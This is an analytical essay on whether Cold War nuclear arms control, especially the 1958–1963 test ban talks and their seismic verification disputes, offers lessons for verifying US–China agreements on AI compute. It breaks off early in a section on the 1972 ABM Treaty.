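# Does the nuclear arms control analogy hold for AI when negotiators share no technical understanding of the systems?

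## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

In arms control, states, usually rivals, agree to limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. The United States and the Soviet Union made the best-known agreements: a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, limits on missile defences in 1972, the abolition of intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and cuts in long-range forces from 1991. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

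Some people now ask whether governments could limit artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty in a similar way. One objection is that the Cold War treaties worked because American and Soviet scientists already shared an understanding of nuclear physics. The United States and China share no such understanding of AI, the objection goes, so neither could check whether the other was keeping an agreement.

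### Verification

Verification is how parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. They can rely on national technical means (satellites, seismographs and other ways of watching a state without its help) or on on-site inspection, in which inspectors visit the state's territory or facilities. Neither gives certainty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the negotiations of early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each figure reflected how much remaining doubt a government would tolerate, which no instrument could determine. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

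People who apply nuclear history to AI often conflate two kinds of checking. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026, written with James McKeon) separates them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works inside a single state to check that a civilian nuclear programme is civilian, and its core task is to detect in good time any diversion of enough nuclear material to matter for a weapon. In arms control verification, states that have agreed to limits check whether each other's conduct fits them. This kind of verification has no standard form. It was extremely intrusive under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, while the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty works entirely at a distance. The objection about missing knowledge concerns checking between rivals, so the many proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are mostly irrelevant to it.

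It also does not apply to agreements that nobody intends to verify. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither includes a means of verification or enforcement, so Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other.

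### Models, training runs and compute

An AI model of the kind at issue is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers do not write the weights. They start from arbitrary values, feed the program data, and have a computer adjust the values again and again until the outputs improve. This long calculation is a training run. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, and people count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The total for a training run is roughly

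number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of capacity in use.

Daley bases his analysis on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Under his rule, China and the United States would each declare in advance any training run above the threshold, and neither would carry out an undeclared one. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of capacity, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

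### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Before they made arms control agreements, the Cold War rivals shared a technical understanding of nuclear weapons.
2. That shared understanding made verification possible.
3. The governments that would negotiate over AI share no such understanding of AI systems.
4. Therefore no verifiable agreement on AI is possible.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises. If the first two premises report the history correctly, shared technical understanding led to verifiable agreements. But something else might also lead to one, so the lack of shared understanding about AI does not rule out a verifiable agreement. To reach the conclusion, one has to assume that shared understanding is necessary for verification, whatever the technology and whatever the rule. If it is only helpful, an AI agreement without it would be slower to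 negotiate, narrower, or more expensive to check, but still possible.

People who took part in nuclear arms control have mostly claimed that shared technical understanding helped, not that it was necessary. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three physicists who took part, credits scientists with important contributions to public debate and as government advisers. In 1989 von Hippel gave a more specific example. He wrote that Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped persuade their government to accept the idea of limiting missile defences, and so contributed to the 1972 treaty. This is good evidence that scientists mattered, but it is much harder to know whether the treaty would have failed without them. There was only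 one superpower rivalry over nuclear weapons, so we can't compare it with another in which scientists played no part. We can, however, compare treaties by how much common knowledge each required.

The third premise also describes only the present, so it doesn't by itself support a conclusion about what can ever happen. Rivals who lack a common understanding today might set out to build one, as governments did in 1958 when they sent experts from both blocs to Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests.

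Shared understanding is not enough by itself, either. Russia and the United States have decades of experience checking each other's missiles, but New START still lapsed. Perry World House says that Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small were key obstacles. So if talks on AI fail, a lack of shared understanding need not be the reason. Some opponents of AI arms control object on grounds other than ignorance. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, argues that Beijing favours such agreements because it intends to cheat on them.

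Lin (2025) makes the published claim closest to the argument's conclusion, judging that international agreements to limit the use of AI in connection with nuclear weapons are unlikely because verifying them would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. That claim is narrower than the argument's conclusion, since it concerns one military use of AI and describes agreements as unlikely rather than impossible. Inspectors verifying a limit on the size of training runs would face a different problem, because they would be looking for large computing facilities rather than for software inside a command system.

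### Three kinds of technical knowledge

"Technical understanding" covers at least three kinds of knowledge, which are knowledge of the device (how a weapon or an AI system works inside), knowledge of effects (what it can do in the world), and knowledge of measurement (how to detect and measure whether a rule is being kept).

A person or a government can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. An analyst who counts missile silos on a satellite photograph doesn't need to know how a warhead ignites. By 1963 both superpowers had exploded many nuclear devices and knew a great deal about how they worked, but they lacked knowledge of measurement, since neither could reliably tell a distant underground explosion from an earthquake. The two Soviet scientists helped to convey a claim about effects before 1972, namely that deploying missile defences would set off a race between offence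 and defence.

The Cold War rivals shared less knowledge of even the bomb itself than the argument suggests. In a paper for a February 2026 roundtable, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Panda recalls that the Manhattan Project's scientists knew there was no essential "secret" of the bomb to keep. The underlying physics was spreading around the world, and the hard parts were engineering problems, such as machining the explosive core. Rivals could therefore understand the same physics while each guarded its own designs.

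The three kinds overlap at one point, when someone has to decide what to limit. The IAEA works with "significant quantities" of enriched uranium and plutonium, which experts can largely derive in advance from the physics of a bomb. Inspectors can then weigh and count the material without repeating the derivation. Panda argues that an equivalent figure for AI compute is much harder to set, because a model's danger also depends heavily on data quality, training methods and system architecture. Anyone drafting a compute threshold therefore faces a real difficulty in making it track the danger, but checking whether a rival has stayed under the threshold is a separate problem.

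It also matters who needs the knowledge. Negotiators have to agree on definitions and decide how much uncertainty their governments can accept. Their advisers must be able to tell them whether a proposed check would detect cheating, so each side needs someone who understands measurement well and has at least some understanding of the device. Inspectors need a procedure and instruments that both sides trust. A diplomat who knows little physics might still negotiate a sound nuclear treaty with a physicist's help. If the third premise means only that the diplomats on each side know little about AI, it is probably true, but their ignorance would do little to prevent a treaty. To support the conclusion, the premise would have to mean that the advisers share no technical understanding either.

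The federation's roundtable of more than 60 specialists shows how easily the two readings can be confused. Participants repeatedly said that policymakers often understand current models too poorly to write precise rules, while AI developers know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave there. Several speakers called this a problem of translation between communities. The gap they described is between professions inside the United States and does not depend on China.

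Shared knowledge can also be missing for different reasons. Nobody may have it, because developers cannot predict everything a model will do from its weights. One side may have it and keep it secret. Or both sides may have it but never have discussed it with each other. A few good meetings between experts would solve only the last problem. If one side is keeping a secret, it has to decide to disclose it, and if nobody has the knowledge, more research is needed.

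### The wider debate over the nuclear analogy

The argument about missing knowledge is part of a larger dispute over whether lessons from nuclear history apply to AI. Influential people often make the comparison. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists several, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

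Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed the scholarly literature on the analogy. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that combined terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation" with "artificial intelligence". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions and followed up reference lists. The 43 works she kept were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation, or argued only for extending existing agreements or law to particular AI applications.

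She sorts the studies into four problem areas. The first covers the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission to failed schemes such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The second covers strategy between rival powers, including arms races and deterrence. The third covers international institutions and agreements, with verification as a dominant theme. The fourth draws lessons for domestic AI safety from the regulation of nuclear power.

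Her central finding is that some uses of the analogy don't require the two technologies to be closely alike. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts for describing AI rivalry, including how it differs from nuclear rivalry. Failures such as the Baruch Plan serve as warnings. Equally ambitious ideas for AI are also easier to raise because statesmen once seriously discussed international control of atomic energy. Daley uses the analogy in a similar way, calling it "methodological, not strategic". He borrows arms control's ways of reasoning about what one can observe and what an inspection gives away, without assuming that Washington and Beijing have the motives of the Cold War powers.

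Hatz's selection biases the result somewhat, since she left out works that rejected the analogy without examining a nuclear case. Her point about warnings still applies here, because the claim that AI agreements will fail for lack of something the nuclear treaties had is itself a lesson drawn from a difference between the two fields. That lesson depends on correctly explaining why the nuclear treaties worked. Critics who mistake a helpful condition for a necessary one will draw the wrong warning, even if they have the history right.

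Other writers think the comparison does more harm than good. Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, a scholar of international relations, described its problems in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes their point that the nuclear world has no equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. In a later podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. They think the same was true of nuclear weapons. Yet Panda and McKeon describe verification as one of the areas where the analogy offers useful guidance, and add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political.

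Some of the differences that critics cite between AI and nuclear weapons do not bear on the argument about knowledge. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* bases its case on AI being a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy. Any broad limit would therefore block more useful applications, and measurement would be harder where a treaty allowed some uses of a model and forbade others. This does not show that rivals need a common theory of how models work.

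Private companies build AI, which affects who holds the technical knowledge. States have monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, so the experts on the device worked for the governments that signed the treaties, or under their control. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. A government might therefore enter negotiations knowing less about its own country's systems than its companies do. It would have to bring in company engineers as advisers and bind the companies by national law, as Daley's imagined agreement would.

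Software is also intangible, and this difference is central because it affects measurement. Many of the works in Hatz's review stress how hard it is to monitor something that changes quickly and leaves little to see. Several therefore focus on hardware. One of them, a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms control if treaties dealt with chips and governments developed the methods in time. Chips are physical objects, but they emit no radiation that inspectors could detect. Trained weights are even harder to track, because anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without repeating the training run that a count of chips might have revealed.

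## Did a shared understanding among scientists produce the first nuclear test ban?

Common knowledge of physics was not enough for arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first major arms control treaty in 1963, eighteen years after the first atomic bombs, following a long negotiation in which scientists took a leading part. Verbatim minutes of the talks survive, so historians can follow closely what the scientists agreed and disagreed on.

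### Agreement on physics without a treaty, 1946 to 1957

In June 1946 the United States made its first proposal, the Baruch Plan. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in producing nuclear materials, from mining onwards, and the United States would give up its bombs once this system was working. The Soviet Union responded with a draft treaty that would ban the weapons first and leave controls for later. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, and other physicists helped Washington work out what a control system would need. That autumn a scientific committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which included a Soviet member, agreed that nothing in the known science made effective control technically impossible. The talks still failed. According to Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the deadlock lasted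 until 1957 because Washington wanted a working control system before any political agreement, while Moscow wanted to ban the bomb first.

The order of inspection and disarmament mattered because only the Americans had bombs in 1946. Under their plan, foreign inspectors would enter Soviet territory while the United States still had its stockpile. The Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm with no way to check whether anyone else was arming. A better understanding of the physics would not have reduced either risk.

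Scientists from the two blocs had little contact until August 1955, when the United Nations brought more than a thousand of them to Geneva for a conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Both sides presented measurements they had made in secret, and their figures for how readily uranium and plutonium nuclei split agreed closely. Private contacts followed. In July 1957 twenty-two scientists, including Americans and Soviets, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the Pugwash conferences became a regular channel between the blocs. By then the two sides shared a good deal of nuclear physics, and some of their future negotiators were getting to know each other, but hardly anyone had studied how to identify a secret underground nuclear explosion.

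Fallout made a test ban urgent. In 1954 debris from a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Scientists disagreed about the wider danger, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), which recounts the talks on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more deaths from cancer if testing continued, while the physicist Edward Teller, who promoted weapons development, thought smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did.

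In 1957 the American and Soviet governments both suggested a test ban as a first step. President Eisenhower insisted that experts agree on a monitoring system before any political talks. Khrushchev called this a delaying tactic and said that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but in May 1958 he agreed to let the experts meet first. Eisenhower had written that technical studies were "necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. Soviet officials took him to mean that a treaty would follow and the experts would settle its details, while the Americans wanted the experts to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

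### The 1958 Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958 and lasted seven weeks. American, British, French and Canadian scientists met Soviet, Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian scientists. James Fisk, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the American delegation, with Robert Bacher, who moderately favoured a test ban, and Ernest Lawrence, who opposed one. Yevgeny Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Soviet side, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Washington sent only junior diplomats because it regarded the job as purely technical. Jacobson and Stein (1966) drew on interviews with most of the American scientists involved for *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*. They found that nobody in Washington had decided how large an undetected explosion the United States could tolerate.

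The experts agreed fairly easily about how to detect explosions in the air and the sea, which produce sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. The Soviet delegation had calculated from theory how far away a listening post could pick up the sound of an explosion. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the true ranges were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted their conclusions with minor changes. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence officers, Scoville calls this the first real sign that the Soviet delegates would accept inconvenient facts to reach agreement.

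Neither side shared everything it knew. To show how well Soviet instruments worked, Fedorov announced that they had detected 32 explosions in that summer's American tests in the Pacific. The United States had made only 14 public. The Americans had planned 32, but two had failed to go off, so Western scientists concluded that his number came from another source, perhaps Soviet ships listening to American radio traffic.

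Underground explosions were much harder to identify. If a bomb goes off deep enough to trap its debris, only seismic waves reach distant instruments, and earthquakes produce those too. The experts accepted one way to tell the two apart, which was the direction the ground first moves at distant stations. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground should first move down at some stations. To use this "first motion", an analyst needs clear records from several stations around the event.

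The experts had data from one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, which the Americans had set off in Nevada on 19 September 1957 with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT). The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, first announced that seismographs had detected the explosion no more than 400 kilometres away, then changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested. In Geneva the Soviet experts wanted to fill the gaps in the data with theory and records of TNT explosions, but the Americans were reluctant to extrapolate so far.

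Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to detect explosions in the air by sound, with existing earthquake observatories helping to detect underground ones. Western scientists objected that a suspect state would be running its own observatories. By switching a few wires, a technician could make an upward first motion look like a downward one and so disguise an explosion as an earthquake. Two American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, then calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90 per cent of underground explosions of one kiloton or more, with first motion visible at five stations.

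William Penney, who led the British scientists, presented a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. It would identify about 90 per cent of continental earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but only a small share of those as weak as a 1-kiloton explosion. Each year, between 20 and 100 events of 5 kilotons or more would remain unexplained. Both sides accepted the plan within a week.

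Most of the gap between 110 and 650 posts came from the choice of how small an explosion to detect. Scoville reports that for a 5-kiloton explosion, the Soviet design needed 130 posts and the Western one 160 to 170, so the remaining disagreement about seismology was modest. But choosing 5 kilotons required a judgement about military risk that seismologists had no special authority to make. Fisk asked Washington whether it could accept the risk and got no answer.

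On 21 August the experts reported that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, within stated limits, and diplomats began negotiating on that basis on 31 October. The experts' report is the best evidence from before 1963 that shared science makes agreement possible, but Soviet political decisions account for a large part of what the experts agreed. Scoville lists three: to allow foreign observers on occasional sampling flights over Soviet territory, to accept 15 to 20 control posts inside the country with at least 30 staff at each, and to accept inspection in principle. Data could convince the Soviet delegates about sound waves, but they needed Moscow's decision to let foreigners in, and they held up the question of flights for several weeks, apparently while they waited for instructions.

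The experts also did not settle which suspicious events would be inspected. Western scientists wanted an inspection after every event that the network could not identify, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

### The breakdown of 1959

In October 1958 the Americans set off several more underground explosions in the Hardtack II test series. On 5 January 1959 their negotiators told the Soviet side that the new records made detection look much harder, partly because the Americans had lowered their estimate of Rainier's seismic magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Each whole step on the magnitude scale means ground waves ten times as large. The revision was smaller than the margin of error of 0.4 either way, but earthquakes become much more common as magnitude falls, so many more of them now resembled a small bomb. First motion was also harder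 to read through background noise than the experts had assumed. The Americans concluded that the Geneva network could do only for explosions of about 20 kilotons what the experts had promised for 5.

Soviet diplomats refused to consider the new data until November, when they agreed to another meeting of experts. Technical Working Group 1 had already met that summer to study tests in space, and had accepted nearly all the American proposals. The talks in Technical Working Group 2, held from 25 November to 18 December 1959, went very differently, although Fisk and Fedorov again led their delegations. According to Jacobson and Stein, the Soviet experts could not endorse any finding that the 1958 network was weaker than promised. The Americans had more freedom, but they knew how much their government cared about control. The day before the talks began, their Secretary of State had said that a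 complete ban would be difficult if the scientists found the instruments inadequate.

The Americans had used the Benioff, a standard American seismograph, and the Soviet experts under Fedorov first objected that it did not match the specification in the 1958 report. In the second week, the two sides discovered that the report's Russian and English texts differed, so each delegation could read the specification as describing its own country's instrument. The Americans then built a seismograph to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside a Benioff like those used for Hardtack. When a small earthquake occurred within eight hours, the new instrument recorded first motion considerably less well than the Benioff. Despite this direct comparison, the Soviet experts continued to reject the Hardtack data because the instruments had not been the agreed ones.

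A theory about how to hide nuclear explosions caused more bitterness. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock springs back instead of deforming permanently, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military, calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, might then look like a 1-kiloton one.

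Latter opposed a test ban, but he presented the theory with the physicist Hans Bethe, who supported one. Bethe admitted that his own calculation at the 1958 conference, which had seemed to rule out such muffling, was wrong. He later said he had felt "deeply embarrassed", since the theory implied that the Soviet Union might cheat on a massive scale. Political bias is unlikely to explain why Bethe argued for a result that damaged his own cause.

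Soviet seismologists first replied that a cavity would make no difference, or might even strengthen the signal. According to Barth, they eventually dismissed as speculation the theory that a cavity would weaken it. Jacobson and Stein report that after informal meetings the seismologists accepted the theory but denied that anyone had shown it worked in practice. That objection had some merit. An American panel had estimated in March 1959 that a cavity would reduce the apparent yield about tenfold. When the Americans later planned a cavity for a test of only 100 tons, they spent more than $3.2 million before construction began.

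### Two formulas for the same explosions

The most consequential dispute was about how strong a signal a small explosion makes, because that determines how many earthquakes an analyst could mistake for an explosion.

The two sides first disagreed about which seismic readings to use. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to leave out two stations in southern California whose readings were far lower than the rest. He also wanted to drop every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion. That range roughly covers a "shadow zone", where a layer deep in the earth spreads the waves out and weakens them, so readings there lower the average. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, insisted on using all valid readings. The American mathematician John Tukey added that other statisticians would look very oddly at a colleague who selected data as the Soviet side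 had. For Blanca, the largest of the underground shots, the average magnitude was 5.1 by the Soviet method and 4.8 by the American. Richards and Zavales, writing long afterwards, treat the Soviet objection as substantive, since the shadow zone is real.

Each side then fitted a line to its data. With M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, the two lines were:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + 2/3 log Y

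The logarithm of 1 is zero, so for a 1-kiloton explosion the American line gives 3.65 and the Soviet line 4.2.

| Yield | American fit | Soviet fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |

The lines nearly coincide at about 20 kilotons, the size of the Blanca shot. They diverge at lower yields, where good records were scarce and the Soviet scientists had excluded data from the smaller explosions.

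In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000, while the Soviet experts said 7,400 at first and 3,000 in their final report. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as numerous with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a difference of 0.55 should change the count by a factor of about 3.5. That is close to the ratio between 25,000 and 7,400, so the difference between the two lines explains the first Soviet figure well. It doesn't explain the further drop to 3,000, which may reflect a lower estimate of how many small earthquakes happen.

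Nobody knew that number. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation, told Congress in 1960 that counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. He said the resulting uncertainty was considerably larger than the whole change from the Hardtack data.

### Why the experts divided by nationality

The meeting produced a short procedural report, an agreed annex on improving instruments and techniques, and three national statements. Barth, who read the minutes, found that each scientist's position "correlated fully with his nationality". No Soviet scientist defended the Benioff and no American criticised it, even though the Americans disagreed sharply among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea.

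Barth argues that the science was uncertain enough for competent people to read it in different ways, and that which reading they chose had large consequences for their governments. He does not conclude that the scientists were merely following orders. The Soviet experts were plainly trying to save the 1958 report, the basis of the case for an immediate ban, but he found no evidence that they disbelieved their own arguments, and the American instructions contained no order to stress disagreement.

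The British fit this pattern less well. Jacobson and Stein note that the British statement basically agreed with the American one, except on magnitude and the number of similar earthquakes. The British government was keener on a ban than the American government, so politics may explain these differences too. But the American figures on both points later proved weak.

The experts agreed in 1958, when they had data from only one underground explosion, and disagreed later, when they had data from several. This counts against the idea that shared knowledge produces agreement. With so little evidence in 1958, each side could accept a compromise without giving up much.

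The talks failed partly because the scientists, who shared an understanding of nuclear physics, lacked knowledge of measurement. A defender of the argument could treat this as the whole explanation, but events in 1960 suggest that it is incomplete. In February the Americans proposed to ban only those underground tests that produced a magnitude of 4.75 or more. In March the Soviet Union accepted that threshold, together with joint research to lower it, on condition that all three nuclear powers also refrained from smaller tests for the time being. Seismologists from both sides met on 11 May to plan the research, and Riznichenko presented an extensive Soviet programme.

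Soviet forces had meanwhile shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed over it on 16 May. On 27 May Tsarapkin announced that his country saw no need for research on its own territory, and the Soviet scientists had to abandon their plans, although nothing in seismology had changed in those two weeks. Jacobson and Stein point out that the scientists already disagreed about experiments with cavities and about small nuclear explosions, so the joint programme might have failed anyway.

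### Three inspections or seven

The negotiators spent much of the next three years arguing about how many on-site inspections to allow. In 1960 the Americans wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in November 1961, and came back with "two to three" in December 1962. By then the Americans had lowered their demand to between eight and ten, and early in 1963 they lowered it to seven.

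Seismology had some bearing on the American figure. In 1960 Washington proposed to inspect 30 per cent of unidentified events, and Richard Latter showed Congress how much the result depended on the network:

| Control posts | Unidentified Soviet events a year | Inspections at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 21 in the Soviet Union, others only in the US and Britain | 53 | 16 |
| The full worldwide network | 28 | 8 |
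| 25 in the Soviet Union, others only in the US and Britain | 20 | 6 |

Four well-placed extra posts would therefore have removed the need for ten inspections. The 30 per cent figure was a guess about how much risk would deter a cheat. Many people also doubted that inspectors would find anything. A study during the Hardtack tests had concluded that inspectors had only a small chance of recovering radioactive debris from a deep explosion, and after hearings in 1960 some members of Congress put the chance of proving a violation close to zero.

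Khrushchev's concern about inspections was espionage. In his letter to Kennedy of 19 December 1962, he offered two or three inspections on condition that Soviet crews flew the inspectors in Soviet aircraft with screened windows and that nobody carried a camera. He presented the offer as a favour to Kennedy, who needed some inspections to get a treaty through the Senate.

Khrushchev also believed that the Americans had already agreed to his number. In October 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had met Fedorov, a friend from the Pugwash conferences. Wiesner told him that if Moscow again accepted a small number of inspections, Washington could probably reduce its own demand. At about the same time, the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov. Khrushchev wrote that Dean had named two to four inspections, while Dean maintained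 that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three because he thought that would settle the matter. Friendship between scientists helped the two governments communicate quickly, but it probably also helped to mislead the Soviet government about what the Americans would accept.

Pugwash also produced the most promising technical idea of these years. At its London conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismographs, soon known as "black boxes", which would need no foreign staff. The Soviet signatories were Riznichenko, the physicist Igor Tamm and Lev Artsimovich, who later helped to argue for limits on missile defences. The Soviet government took up the idea in December and suggested three sites, while the Americans thought seven might be enough. The boxes would have reduced the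 number of doubtful events, but the Americans still wanted inspections for the rest. Moscow had hoped that the boxes would make inspections unnecessary.

### What the 1963 treaty left out

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, tried briefly for a complete ban, and initialled the partial one ten days later. The Americans had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but their hosts told them the Soviet seismologists were all away or unavailable.

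The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and anywhere else if the explosion spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. None of its five short articles provides for control posts, inspections or any other form of verification.

The parties could do without a shared understanding among scientists because they relied on national technical means. William Foster, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a Senate subcommittee in 1962 that the United States could detect all but small atmospheric tests from outside Soviet territory, and that underwater tests were also fairly easy to detect. Tests in space could be difficult to detect, he said, but monitoring posts on Soviet soil would help only modestly. Each government could therefore draw its own conclusions without its scientists having to accept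 the other side's formula. The negotiators left out underground tests because Washington would not ban them without inspections and Moscow would not accept the inspections Washington wanted.

The experts of 1958 deserve some credit. They had agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and under water, and this agreement held when the one on seismology broke down. But it had been available for almost five years before the ban was signed. Senator Albert Gore proposed a partial ban in November 1958, and Eisenhower suggested a version of one in April 1959. Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's proposal because it would let the Americans go on testing underground. Jacobson and Stein report that most analysts gave much of the credit for the Soviet change of mind to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought both governments close to nuclear war.

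### Would better seismology have produced a full ban?

Richards and Zavales compared the American estimates of 1959 with what seismologists later learned. Romney had told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. He had counted about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more worldwide, but the later figure was about 7,500. He had also underestimated the proposed network's ability to detect weak signals.

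Later work revised both sides' formulas. It put a 1-kiloton explosion at the Nevada test site at magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the American figure of 3.65 and the Soviet figure of 4.2. At the main Soviet test site, where hard rock carried the waves better, the figure was 4.45, higher than even the Soviet experts had claimed. The comparison is rough because the revised formulas use later magnitude scales, but it suggests that a secret test at the Soviet site would have been easier to detect than either delegation thought. The two governments did not jointly measure explosions at each other's test sites until 1988.

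The method both sides had agreed on in 1958 also proved unreliable, because background noise often hides the first motion. Research in the early 1960s produced a better method, after the US government had increased its spending on seismology more than thirtyfold. Earthquakes and explosions both send fast waves through the deep earth and slow waves along the surface, but an explosion's surface waves are much weaker than those of an earthquake of the same apparent size. By comparing the two kinds of wave, seismologists could identify nearly all shallow events above about magnitude 4.5. So the belief the experts shared in 1958 was largely mistaken, and an agreement built on it might have run into trouble once the network started work.

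There is a serious case that better science would have allowed a full ban. Washington justified its demand for inspections by the number of events that seismographs could not identify, and it reduced its demands as the estimates fell. In 1962, new earthquake counts cut the expected number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and American officials soon spoke of 10 to 15 unidentified events. If the estimate of unidentified events had been near zero, the Americans would have found it much harder to insist on seven inspections.

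But some of the later knowledge came from tests that a full ban would have prevented. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after 1963, and seismologists learned much of what they know from recording them. Negotiators in 1963 could not have had the same confidence, although better earthquake counts and the study of surface waves would have given them some of it.

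Other obstacles had little to do with seismology. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported even the partial treaty only if the country kept up an extensive programme of underground tests. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have approved the complete ban Kennedy was offering, even if Khrushchev had accepted it. Opponents could also have cited explosions too small to detect, or Latter's cavities. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the American government had wanted in 1963, but both governments kept testing underground for another two decades.

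## What did later nuclear treaties require each side to know?

While underground testing continued, the two governments began to negotiate limits on the missiles that would carry the warheads. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement, usually called SALT I, limited the missiles themselves. Neither provided for inspections. Each side relied on satellites and other national technical means of verification, and promised not to interfere with the other side's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it.

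### Missile defence

The ABM Treaty depended more than any other nuclear treaty on shared knowledge of effects, because it rested on the claim that defences would only drive the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders did not hold this view at first. Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation in a later round of talks, sums up their early position in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral". The Soviet Union was already building a defence around Moscow when the head of the American disarmament agency suggested in January 1964 that both countries give up large defensive systems. According to Sokov (2019), in *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente*, the Soviet side took some time to persuade but then never changed its mind.

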